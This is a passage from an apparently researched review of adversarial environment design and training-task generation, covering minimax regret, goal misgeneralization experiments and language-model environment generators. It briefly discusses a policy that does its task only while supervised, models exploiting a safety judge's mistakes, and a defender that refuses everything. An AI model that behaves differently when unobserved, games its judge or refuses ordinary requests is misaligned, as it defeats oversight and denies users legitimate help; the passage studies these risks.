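
$$\min_{x}\ \max_{y}\ \ y^{\top} s(\pi_x, \Lambda) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(y)$$

where $s(\pi_x, \Lambda)$ lists the student's regret on each level, $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the entropy of the list and α sets how much entropy counts.

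Without the entropy term, the adversary would put all its weight on the level with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the student could shift all that weight to another level. With the term, the adversary has exactly one best list for any student, and that list changes smoothly as the student changes. If the list has no other constraints, each level's weight is proportional to exp(*s*/α), where *s* is the regret on that level. For two levels with regrets of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are about 95% and 5% when α = 0.2, and 65% and 35% when α = 1.

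The convergence theorem makes several assumptions:

- The number of levels, the length of episodes and the size of rewards are all finite.
- The policy changes smoothly with its parameters and always gives every action some minimum probability.
- The adversary always gives every level some minimum probability.
- The adversary's score is the student's regret or its negative return, so that the game is zero-sum.
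- The student learns much more slowly than the adversary, which keeps the adversary close to its best reply.

Under these conditions, for any chosen ε, training finds a policy where the gradient of the student's worst-case objective is smaller than ε. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, so halving ε can require 16 times as many steps.

A small gradient means that no small change to the policy would help much, but this does not make it a minimax-regret policy. A student that almost never reaches the goal can also have a tiny gradient, because small changes rarely produce a success. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training meets the condition, not necessarily the last one. Unlike the older theorems, it shows that training reaches the kind of policy it describes, but it guarantees less about how good that policy is.

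The practical algorithm, NCC, departs from the theory. It normally keeps replacing low-scoring levels with new ones, trains the student with PPO, and often scores levels by learnability, which is not zero-sum with the student's return. For tasks that don't have a simple success or failure outcome, Monette and colleagues generalise learnability by taking the standard deviation of a level's returns and scaling it down when the level's average return is far from the buffer average.

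In mazes where the true regret can be computed, NCC with regret did much better than every other method on the worst-fraction test. This supports the earlier finding that regret is a good target when the algorithm can measure it. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC improved considerably on earlier methods only when it used learnability, and the theorem does not cover that version.

### When the adversary teaches the wrong odds

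Even when the game converges with exact regret, it can mislead the student about how likely random events are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see in advance. An adversary that looks for difficult levels will show the car a lot of ice, and the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fair weather.

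Suppose that 10% of real roads are icy and the car has to choose its speed before it can tell whether the road is icy. Here are invented returns for each choice.

| | Dry road | Icy road | Average with 10% ice | Average with 40% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Drive slowly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Driving fast is better on real roads, but it has a regret of 0.6 on ice, while driving slowly has a regret of 0.4 on a dry road. At equilibrium, the adversary shows ice 40% of the time, which makes both speeds equally good, and the car drives fast on 40% of its trips. Its regret is then 0.24 on both kinds of road, which is the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve. Its average return on real roads is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, well below the 0.9 it would get by always driving fast.

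Minimax regret works as intended here by protecting against every possible share of icy roads, but this is wasteful if the developer knows the actual share. The adversary's distortion of frequencies matters only for facts that the student cannot infer from what it has seen so far. If ice were always visible, the car could choose the right speed for each road, however often the adversary showed ice.

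The simplest correction is to sample ice at its true rate of 10% instead of letting the adversary control it. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works well when the hidden fact affects only the final reward. Otherwise the student gets less practice, because a car that rarely drives on ice in training also rarely has to recover from a skid.

Their method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), keeps the practice and corrects the odds. The adversary still picks the levels and the student still plays them. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

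1. It takes the student's history of observations and actions and computes how likely each hidden state is under the true odds.
2. It draws one of those states and sets the simulator to it.
3. It applies the student's action there, and trains the student on the reward and next state that result.

At the start of a trip, the history contains no information about ice. Even if the adversary has picked an icy road, the algorithm draws ice with 10% probability, so driving fast earns 0.9 on average and the car learns to drive fast.

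Suppose the car skids slightly on 80% of icy roads and 5% of dry ones. Under the true odds, a skid occurs on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of roads, and the chance of ice after a skid is 0.08/0.125 = 64%. When the adversary shows ice 40% of the time, skids occur on 35% of roads, and a student trained on the raw levels would learn that a skid means ice 91% of the time. With SAMPLR, the student still gets nearly three times the natural amount of practice after skids, but its rewards reflect the correct 64%.

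Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for these corrected rewards is also optimal under the true odds, for every history that training visits. In two test domains, SAMPLR learned robust policies where robust PLR failed.

The method needs a simulator that can jump to any chosen state, and the true odds or a good estimate of them. It also assumes that the adversary never completely drops a level that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks this last assumption, because the adversary can end up showing only T-mazes.

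### Which repairs keep a worst-case guarantee

ReMiDi keeps the minimax-regret guarantee and adds protection on other levels if each game in its series reaches equilibrium. NCC's theory doesn't need to assume convergence, but it covers only a fixed set of levels, and training may end at a poor local solution. MNA still uses regret as its objective but has no guarantee when a learned network supplies the values. MNA's rule for levels that the student has never solved also removes some solvable levels where regret is highest.

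Jiang and colleagues argue that SAMPLR inherits robust PLR's guarantee, but that guarantee has to be read as applying only under the true odds. In the example, the corrected car always drives fast, so its regret on an icy road is 0.6, compared with 0.24 for the minimax-regret policy. A developer should accept that higher regret only if they trust the 10% figure to hold in the climate where the car is deployed.

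SFL and PACE give up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Suppose a student has mastered every level except one solvable kind, which it always fails. Its regret on those levels is as high as possible, but its learnability is zero on every level, and once the value network predicts failure, an update on the failed levels will barely change the student's parameters. Neither score favors those levels, so the student may never learn them.

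## Can adversarial environments stop a policy from learning the wrong goal?

The corner-running mouse in the cheese mazes can find its way through unfamiliar walls, but it then stops in an empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: the policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. This can be worse than lacking the skill to solve a level, because the policy uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal, and making it more capable doesn't help.

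### How a policy learns the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, agents tended to miss it and run to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going right led to the same reward.

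Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent the failure. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

These remedies are easy to apply if the developer already knows which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the case where the developer hasn't noticed that the coin is always on the right, or the cheese always in the corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is outside the corner. An adversary that searches for high regret should therefore find those levels without any information about corners.

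### Levels that separate two goals

Their analysis compares the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. Let $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return on level θ under the true goal and $\tilde{U}^{\theta}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

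$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde{U}^{\theta}(\pi)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret of more than *C* under the true goal.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse can reach it, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese. A maze where walls seal off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns 0 there, so training on it doesn't favor either goal.

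The dangerous distribution shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the training mix and a larger share β of the deployment mix.

### Why a high average permits the wrong goal

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment. Writing $U^{\Lambda}(\pi)$ for the average return over a mix of levels Λ, that policy satisfies

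$$U^{\Lambda_{\text{train}}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} U^{\Lambda_{\text{train}}}(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad U^{\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} U^{\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

As noted earlier, failing completely on 1% of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Suppose that 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, and that the best achievable return is 0.9 on every level. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly but earns nothing on the distinguishing levels averages 0.891 in training, compared with the best possible 0.9. If 95% of deployment levels distinguish the goals, the same policy averages 0.045 in deployment.

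The theorem shows only that such a policy can count as nearly optimal. Whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily, which the theorem doesn't model.

### Why minimax regret rules it out

The second theorem is the robustness guarantee for minimax regret mentioned earlier. For a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum and any deployment mix Λ on the design space,

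$$U^{\Lambda}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} U^{\Lambda}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

This follows because an agent that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best return under every mix of levels must also be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum, because a mix can consist of a single level.

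The adversary doesn't have to be perfect. If the student is within ε of its best response and the adversary's mix of environments is within δ of the highest regret available, the bound becomes ε + δ. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of their environment, and for these Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

ε limits the average shortfall in the first theorem and the shortfall on the worst level in the second. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, domain randomization would have to come within 0.0001 of the best average to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 on those levels. The second theorem assumes that training has achieved a similar precision on every level. Its practical value depends on whether an adversary can make rare levels common enough for training to reach that precision.

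Both theorems also measure performance against the best achievable return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such results cannot separate catastrophic outcomes from merely suboptimal ones. They propose comparing the agent's performance with what would happen if it were not deployed. A mouse that misses the cheese has high regret but does no harm. But if the reward function deducts only 0.005 for a disaster, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum could cause that disaster on every level.

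### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments on 13 × 13 grids, where each tile had a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent saw the whole grid.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
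| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Opening a chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, a mouse that grabs every key it can find does well. With ten keys and three chests, the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it will never use.

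Abdel Sadek and colleagues included 0% and 100% distinguishing levels as baselines, in addition to the shares from 0.001% to 10% mentioned earlier. They compared domain randomization with robust replay and ACCEL. ACCEL's edits could, for example, move walls or the mouse's starting position, but they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both adversarial methods used two measures of regret, one estimated and one exact. Estimated regret was the student's highest return so far on the level minus its latest average return. Exact regret replaced the highest return so far with the best achievable return, which an algorithm computed from shortest paths. For keys and chests, the algorithm checked 21,600 orders of collection per level. No such calculation is available for most realistic tasks, so the exact measure shows what better estimates might achieve.

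### Where each method fails

Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing levels in the corner mazes and in keys and chests, compared with 1% on the dish.

In the corner mazes, robust replay and ACCEL both learned the right goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, with either exact or estimated regret, and some of these combinations still worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, including one distinguishing level in 100,000. Robust replay with estimated regret was the least robust adversarial combination. Neither method could amplify distinguishing levels when training contained none.

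Several checks suggest that the policies that failed had learned the wrong goal and weren't simply incompetent. They still did well on ordinary levels, and in the mazes with cheese they went to the corner or the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze. Policies trained with more advanced methods generally reached it in more of them, but some had blind spots, positions where the mouse failed to get the cheese.

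An adversary that minimised return did not help. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels in its buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Policies trained with it performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

The main comparison favours the adversarial methods because, although all methods trained on the same number of steps, robust replay and ACCEL played roughly two more steps to score levels for each one they trained on. Their training runs on the cheese environments took about 80 minutes instead of 40. A longer experiment on the dish suggests that this extra play doesn't explain the result. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually learned the right goal after more than 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods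 did after 200 million.

The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on how the agent sees the level, so they are not general safety margins. In the dish experiment, the agent saw a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid to make the proxy goal easier to learn. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding more made domain randomization much more likely to produce a policy that pursued the dish, while the adversarial methods' results changed little.

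Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments by October 2026. The closest follow-up, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), studied which goals agents learn without an adversary. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested which of two objects each agent preferred. Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued the new target's other feature less. Brown and Young did not test whether this also happens within a single training run. If it does, an adversary that finds distinguishing levels late may have to undo a proxy goal that the policy already holds.

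### Why ACCEL lost to random sampling in keys and chests

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization, but ACCEL with exact regret did very well. Both versions used the same edits and the same learning algorithm for the student, so the difference must come from the measure of regret.

The estimate works only if the student does well on a level at least once. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, and a student that wanders around collecting keys seldom opens them all quickly by chance. Its best return so far therefore stays low, and so does its estimated regret. Ordinary levels have ten chests, so lucky runs are more common. The invented returns below show how this can reverse the ranking.

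| Level | Best achievable | Student's best so far | Student's latest average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With exact regret, the adversary would choose the level with three chests, but with estimated regret it chooses the level with three keys and ten chests, where hoarding keys does little harm. ACCEL then makes edited copies of that level with the same numbers of keys and chests, and these can fill the buffer. Robust replay uses the same faulty scores but can only store levels that it draws at random, so the error spreads more slowly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation. Their measurements fit it, because the adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would in every setting except keys and chests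 with estimated regret.

Newer scores might help. The score from Mead and colleagues doesn't depend on an earlier high return, but their experiments measured whether agents solved mazes and didn't test which goal the agents had learned.

### When no training level separates the goals

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can reach. In another experiment, ACCEL's edits could create distinguishing levels. The buffer filled with these levels even when the original training mix contained none, and ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization. In the corner mazes, the new edit moved the cheese to a random place, which a developer might include without suspecting a problem. In keys and chests, the new edit chose at random between levels with few keys and levels with few chests, which is less obvious to include unless the developer already suspects the problem.

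A design space can also cover only part of the relevant variation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies with distinguishing levels in which the cheese stayed within a small region around the corner, then tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed for every region size, but the adversarial methods sometimes succeeded. The CoinRun agents generalised from a limited region without an adversary, but the coin's position varied in all their training levels.

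Choosing environments by regret cannot separate two goals if no environment in the design space separates them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a result about this case. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies on every training input, but on some other input, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does very badly on the right one. Training that accepts any capable agent that behaves optimally on the training inputs may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal on the new input. The proof constructs an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Because this agent already behaves optimally in training, more training on the same inputs would not correct it.

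This matters most for differences that a simulator can't reproduce. For example, a policy might learn to do the task only while someone is supervising it. If developers supervise every training level, and the policy can tell, "do the task" and "do the task while supervised" earn the same reward on every level. An adversary could search the whole design space without finding a level where the two goals lead to different behavior.

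Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that such cases may need other methods. One possibility is an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes another agent, ACE, which kept learning on levels of the CoinRun game where the coin had moved. ACE received no reward information on those levels, but reportedly learned to pursue the coin.

### When the reward is wrong on rare levels

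Finding a level that distinguishes the true goal from a wrong one helps only if the reward function favours the true goal there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how this assumption can fail. Designers check a reward in the scenarios they have in mind, but the same reward may lead to undesired behaviour in new ones.

Suppose a camera detects whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but in one level in 10,000 it misclassifies a yellow tile as cheese. Under domain randomization, this error hardly affects training. But an adversary calculates regret from the camera's output, so a mouse that walks past the yellow tile to the real cheese appears to have missed a quicker reward. The adversary then generates more levels with yellow tiles until the mouse learns to prefer the tiles. The second theorem still holds in this example, but it applies to the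 reward function the developer wrote, not the goal the developer intended.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Their agent infers the possible true objectives from the reward and the environment it was written for, then plans cautiously in new environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose similar future work, in which training would treat the goal as uncertain on rare levels and still encourage safe behaviour.

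Regret can also help find errors in a reward function before it is used for training. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used a form of regret to choose environments that a designer could examine to correct the reward function. With a simulated designer, this led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy but triggered undesirable behaviour in subtle ways. The approach requires a designer who can recognise the right behaviour when shown an environment, which a simulated designer can always do because it knows the true reward.

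### Whether stronger systems make stronger adversaries

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should become more useful as AI systems improve, because more capable systems could also serve as adversaries that are better at finding or building the rare levels where a policy pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, techniques that only make a policy more competent in new situations could make matters worse if its goal is wrong. They concede that current methods don't always find minimax-regret policies and that regret is hard to estimate in complex tasks.

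The experiments give limited support to the argument. The more flexible adversary did better when regret was exact, but ACCEL's flexibility made the results worse when regret was estimated in the keys and chests environment. A stronger adversary therefore also needs a better estimate of regret, and a more capable system might provide one by playing the levels itself, as the antagonist does in PAIRED. Such a system would also be better at finding levels where the reward function is wrong.

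Robust replay and ACCEL rely on random sampling and random edits, so neither becomes more capable as AI systems improve. Testing the prediction would require training increasingly capable learned adversaries against students that improve along with them.

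## How are training environments generated for language models?

ACCEL can edit a maze by moving walls at random because the result is still a maze. Checking success is also simple, since the agent either reached the goal or didn't. Random edits to a programming task would mostly produce nonsense, and checking an answer requires another program. Researchers who generate environments for language models therefore write the generators by hand or have a language model write the tasks. They then spend much of their effort making sure that the tasks and their checkers are sound.

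### What an environment contains

*CoTrace* (2026) defines a task for a command-line agent as an instruction, the initial state of a sandbox (an isolated computer system), and a deterministic program that checks the final state. For example, the instruction might be to move every log file older than 30 days into an archive folder. The sandbox contains the files, and the program checks the original folder and the archive afterwards. The model acts through a harness, software that formats its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the output.

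Reasoning problems need no sandbox. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a text template together with a program that generates problems and a program that scores answers. Its sorting environment can generate any number of lists to sort, so it contains many levels, whereas a command-line environment is usually a single level.

A developer who can produce tasks still has to decide which ones the student should get. Three designs are common:

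- A generator aims for tasks that the student solves at a target rate, such as half the time.
- A designer, usually a language model, studies the student's failures and writes or configures new tasks around them.
- An adversary earns more reward the worse the student does.

These designs differ most in how they treat a task that the student never solves. A generator with a target success rate avoids it, while an adversary favors it even if it is impossible. A designer that analyzes failures could do either, depending on whether it detects that the task is impossible.

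### RLVE: difficulty that follows the success rate

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand. They drew on programming contests, mathematical operations, optimisation, classical algorithms, logic puzzles and NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Each environment has its own difficulty scale, such as the length of the list in a sorting task. They designed these scales so that a model that can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones.

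Training works as follows:

1. Every environment starts at difficulty 0.
2. For each new problem, the algorithm picks an environment at random, with equal probability, and then a difficulty at random from that environment's current range.
3. The environment generates the problem, the model writes several answers without running any code, and the checker scores them.
4. The algorithm counts correct answers at the top difficulty. When it has enough attempts, it raises the top by one if at least 90% were correct, and then restarts the count.
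5. If the range has become too wide, the algorithm removes the lowest difficulty.

If the maximum width is four, a model that has reached difficulty 6 gets problems of difficulty 3 to 6. It has already passed most of these difficulties, but it can still learn from them. With eight answers per problem and a 90% chance of success on each, at least one answer is wrong 57% of the time, and GRPO can then produce a gradient.

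RLVE has no adversary. An environment where the model is stuck stays at its current difficulty and gets the same share of training as every other environment.

To test adaptive difficulty by itself, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and multiplication. With a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 1, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. With a range of 0 to 100, only a small fraction of problems were at a useful difficulty. Adaptive difficulty performed about as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20, or better, even though the test used almost exactly that range. It also did better than a fixed range when four models each trained on 256 environments at once. By step 400, the top difficulty varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single fixed range would have suited them all.

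The main experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points, using about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU hours added 0.49 points, but this was a weak baseline because the model had already stopped improving with that training. In a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training with RLVE beat training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, by about 2 points with the same setup.

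These gains may not extend to stronger models. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on RLVE's environments as a baseline and measured their average scores over eight benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 49.2% to 50.3%, but the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 72.4% to 69.2% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B from 71.0% to 69.5%. These runs lasted only 100 steps. They also may not have used RLVE's adaptive difficulty, because Shi and colleagues describe the baseline as fixed-environment training.

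### Models that write tasks for a target success rate

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a second language model, the simulator, to write tasks for the student. The simulator writes a batch of variations on a task, the student attempts them, and $\hat{p}$ is the share it solves. The simulator's reward is

$$R_{\text{env}}(\hat{p}) = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - \alpha)^2\right)$$

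where α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls away from the target. The student trains with GRPO on its own reward for solving the tasks. The simulator gains nothing by defeating the student completely, because a success rate of 0 earns it no more than a success rate of 1.

With α = 0.5, this reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, since $p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - (p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Guo and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared size of the student's gradient estimate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), up to constant factors. But the squared size includes the estimate's noise, as with PACE's parameter changes, so the result doesn't show that the student improves fastest on tasks where *p*(1 − *p*) is highest.

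GenEnv tested a student with 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering tool use, household tasks, question answering and travel planning. Training with GenEnv improved on baselines of the same size by up to 40.3%. On one of the tool-use benchmarks, it also did better than training on 3.3 times as many tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had written in advance.

Shi and colleagues propose EvoEnv, in which a single model writes environments, which are Python programs that generate and score problems, and also learns to solve those problems. The model's reward for writing a valid environment is highest when it solves 30% of the problems. Shi and colleagues chose a target below one half because problems solved half the time soon become too easy. The model also earns a bonus for environments that differ from earlier ones.

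EvoEnv started with ten hand-written environments and added 840 more in 100 steps with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the problems got harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen RLVE environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. EvoEnv raised the three models' average scores on the eight benchmarks to 53.1%, 74.8% and 73.2%. Matching difficulty was not enough without variety, since removing the novelty bonus in the test with Qwen3-4B-Thinking cut the average gain from 2.4 points to 0.6.

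### Redesigning the generator from the model's failures

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let the student control the generator's settings, a method they call LLM-as-Environment-Engineer. The task is a grid puzzle in which the language model plans paths for several agents, which must all reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. Each of the eight grid sizes has three settings: its share of the training puzzles, the proportion of holes, and how often an agent has to wait for another to pass.

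In each round, the model first trains with GRPO on 4,000 puzzles. It then attempts a fixed validation set, and a program counts its errors by type and grid size. The model receives these counts together with earlier settings and their results, general design advice and a description of the training reward. It then proposes the 24 settings for the next round. It doesn't write puzzles or change the checker, which limits the mistakes it can make.

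Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with two agents and tested it on puzzles with three, four and five. The table gives the percentage of answers with valid paths for every agent.

| Model | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with random settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with its own settings | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
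| Kimi-K2.5, no further training | 46.2 | 27.0 | 13.5 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came simply from training on the puzzle. Choosing the settings added 11 points with three agents and fewer than 4 with five. Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model chose better settings than the original model, which suggests learning the task helped it identify its own weaknesses.

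### Environment evolution: making command-line tasks harder

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that generating tasks from a student model's failures is inherently limited, because the new tasks reflect one student's weaknesses on one set of starting tasks, and failures become rare as the student improves. The paper's method generates harder tasks without feedback from the student.

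They treat a solution as a series of *L* steps, each of which applies a skill κ in a scenario σ. For a task with goal *g*, they define difficulty as

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(-\log p(\sigma_{t-1} \mid g) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_{t-1}, g)\right)$$

Here *p* measures how common a scenario or skill is in general, regardless of what a particular model finds hard. A task can therefore become harder by requiring more steps or a less common scenario or skill.

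A group of language-model agents makes these changes:

1. One agent lists the scenarios and skills needed to solve the current task.
2. It adds steps, replaces scenarios or replaces skills, and writes a plan for the corresponding changes to the task. A reviewer sends the plan back until it is acceptable.
3. Another agent edits the instruction, the files and the checker.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails. A model also reviews the task's quality.
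5. If the task can't be repaired, the system tries another kind of change. Otherwise the new task becomes the starting point for the next generation, up to 15 generations.

Training still adapts to the student. It begins with the earliest generation of each task and moves on when the student succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. The student's success rate therefore controls the order of the tasks but not their content.

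Fan and colleagues trained two models with GRPO for 200 steps and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks according to *Task-CoEvolve* (2026). They built two baselines with the same number of environments and the same task-writing model, Claude Opus 5. One analysed the student's failures and wrote new tasks every 50 steps. The other built larger tasks by merging ones that the student had failed.

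| Student | Merged tasks | Tasks based on failures | Environment evolution | Gain from environment evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.0% | 62.9% | 71.5% | 14.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.8% | 55.1% | 64.9% | 18.0 points |

Fan and colleagues tested each model on the benchmark every 10 steps and reported its best score, so the gains of 14.4 and 18.0 points are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between methods is more reliable because each method's score was chosen the same way. Environment evolution's lead over the failure-based method corresponds to eight or nine of the 89 tasks. That is good evidence that this version of environment evolution outperforms this version of the failure-based method, but Fan and colleagues designed both.

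### GRADUS: covering the rules of a known environment

Some developers already know which system the agent will work in, such as an airline's booking system. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed GRADUS to generate tasks that cover the rules of such a system. Like environment evolution, GRADUS doesn't base what it generates on the student's failures.

A language model first turns the system's rules and tools into a list of actions, with the conditions for each outcome. Cancelling a booking, for example, should lead to a refund if the customer is eligible and a refusal if not. The generator uses a running record of the outcomes that tasks already cover to concentrate on those they don't. It then makes tasks harder by adding requests, repeating an action across several bookings, or making one action change the conditions for another. An untrained student model's average success rate fell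 from 87% on the simplest tasks to 17% on the most complex.

Ping and colleagues tested GRADUS on airline, retail and telecom customer service and on three sets of tasks for an in-car assistant. With Qwen3-8B as the student and Claude Opus 4.5 writing the tasks, it averaged 76% across the six test sets. The best of three other ways of generating tasks averaged 59% with the same student, task-writing model and amount of data.

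The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 53% to 80% by imitating successful demonstrations, then to 86% after GRPO. Most of the gain came from imitation, so GRADUS provides more evidence about how to write training tasks than about how to choose them for reinforcement learning.

### Adversaries that gain when the student fails

COvolve is the clearest zero-sum case among these systems, because its environment designer tries to minimise the student's success rate. The language model GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the student, which is a set of Python programs. Training changes these programs but not GPT-5.2's parameters.

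In each round, GPT-5.2 writes several modified versions of the latest policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that does best on the latest level. It then runs every policy on every level for 100 episodes and uses the results to update the equilibrium mixture of policies described earlier. Finally, GPT-5.2 writes several modified levels, and the algorithm keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

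The usual problem with this payoff is impossible levels. Sygkounas and colleagues avoid them by making the designer use prewritten functions that keep the levels feasible. They suggest regret as a payoff for future work.

COvolve was tested on grid mazes, obstacle navigation and simulated driving. The latest policy tended to do worse on earlier levels, while the mixture of policies kept most of its performance. In a town that the designer had never used, the mixture scored 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the latest policy and 0.13 for an equal mixture of all policies. In three unfamiliar kinds of maze, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time. These tests used only two runs of the whole process, and the test mazes were simpler than the levels the designer had produced.

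*SPADE* (2026) is closer to PAIRED. One language model both writes environments and learns to act in them, and its reward for writing them is an estimate of regret based on hints. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this beat the strongest fixed-environment baseline by an average of 5.3 points in games. The regret estimate also worked better than a score based on the student's recent progress.

Adversarial training can also be used to improve safety. An attacker model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a defender model earns reward for answering safely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and reported that the defender resisted adversarial prompts better than one trained against a fixed attacker.

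Impossible levels are less of a problem in this game because the defender can almost always refuse. But a defender that refuses everything would also win, so the training has to reward helpful answers to ordinary requests. Both models can also learn to exploit any mistakes made by the person or system that judges safety.

### Impossible tasks, faulty checkers and shortcuts

A faulty task in a fixed dataset wastes some training. A faulty task can do more damage when the system uses the student's results to decide what to generate next, and the damage depends on the kind of fault.

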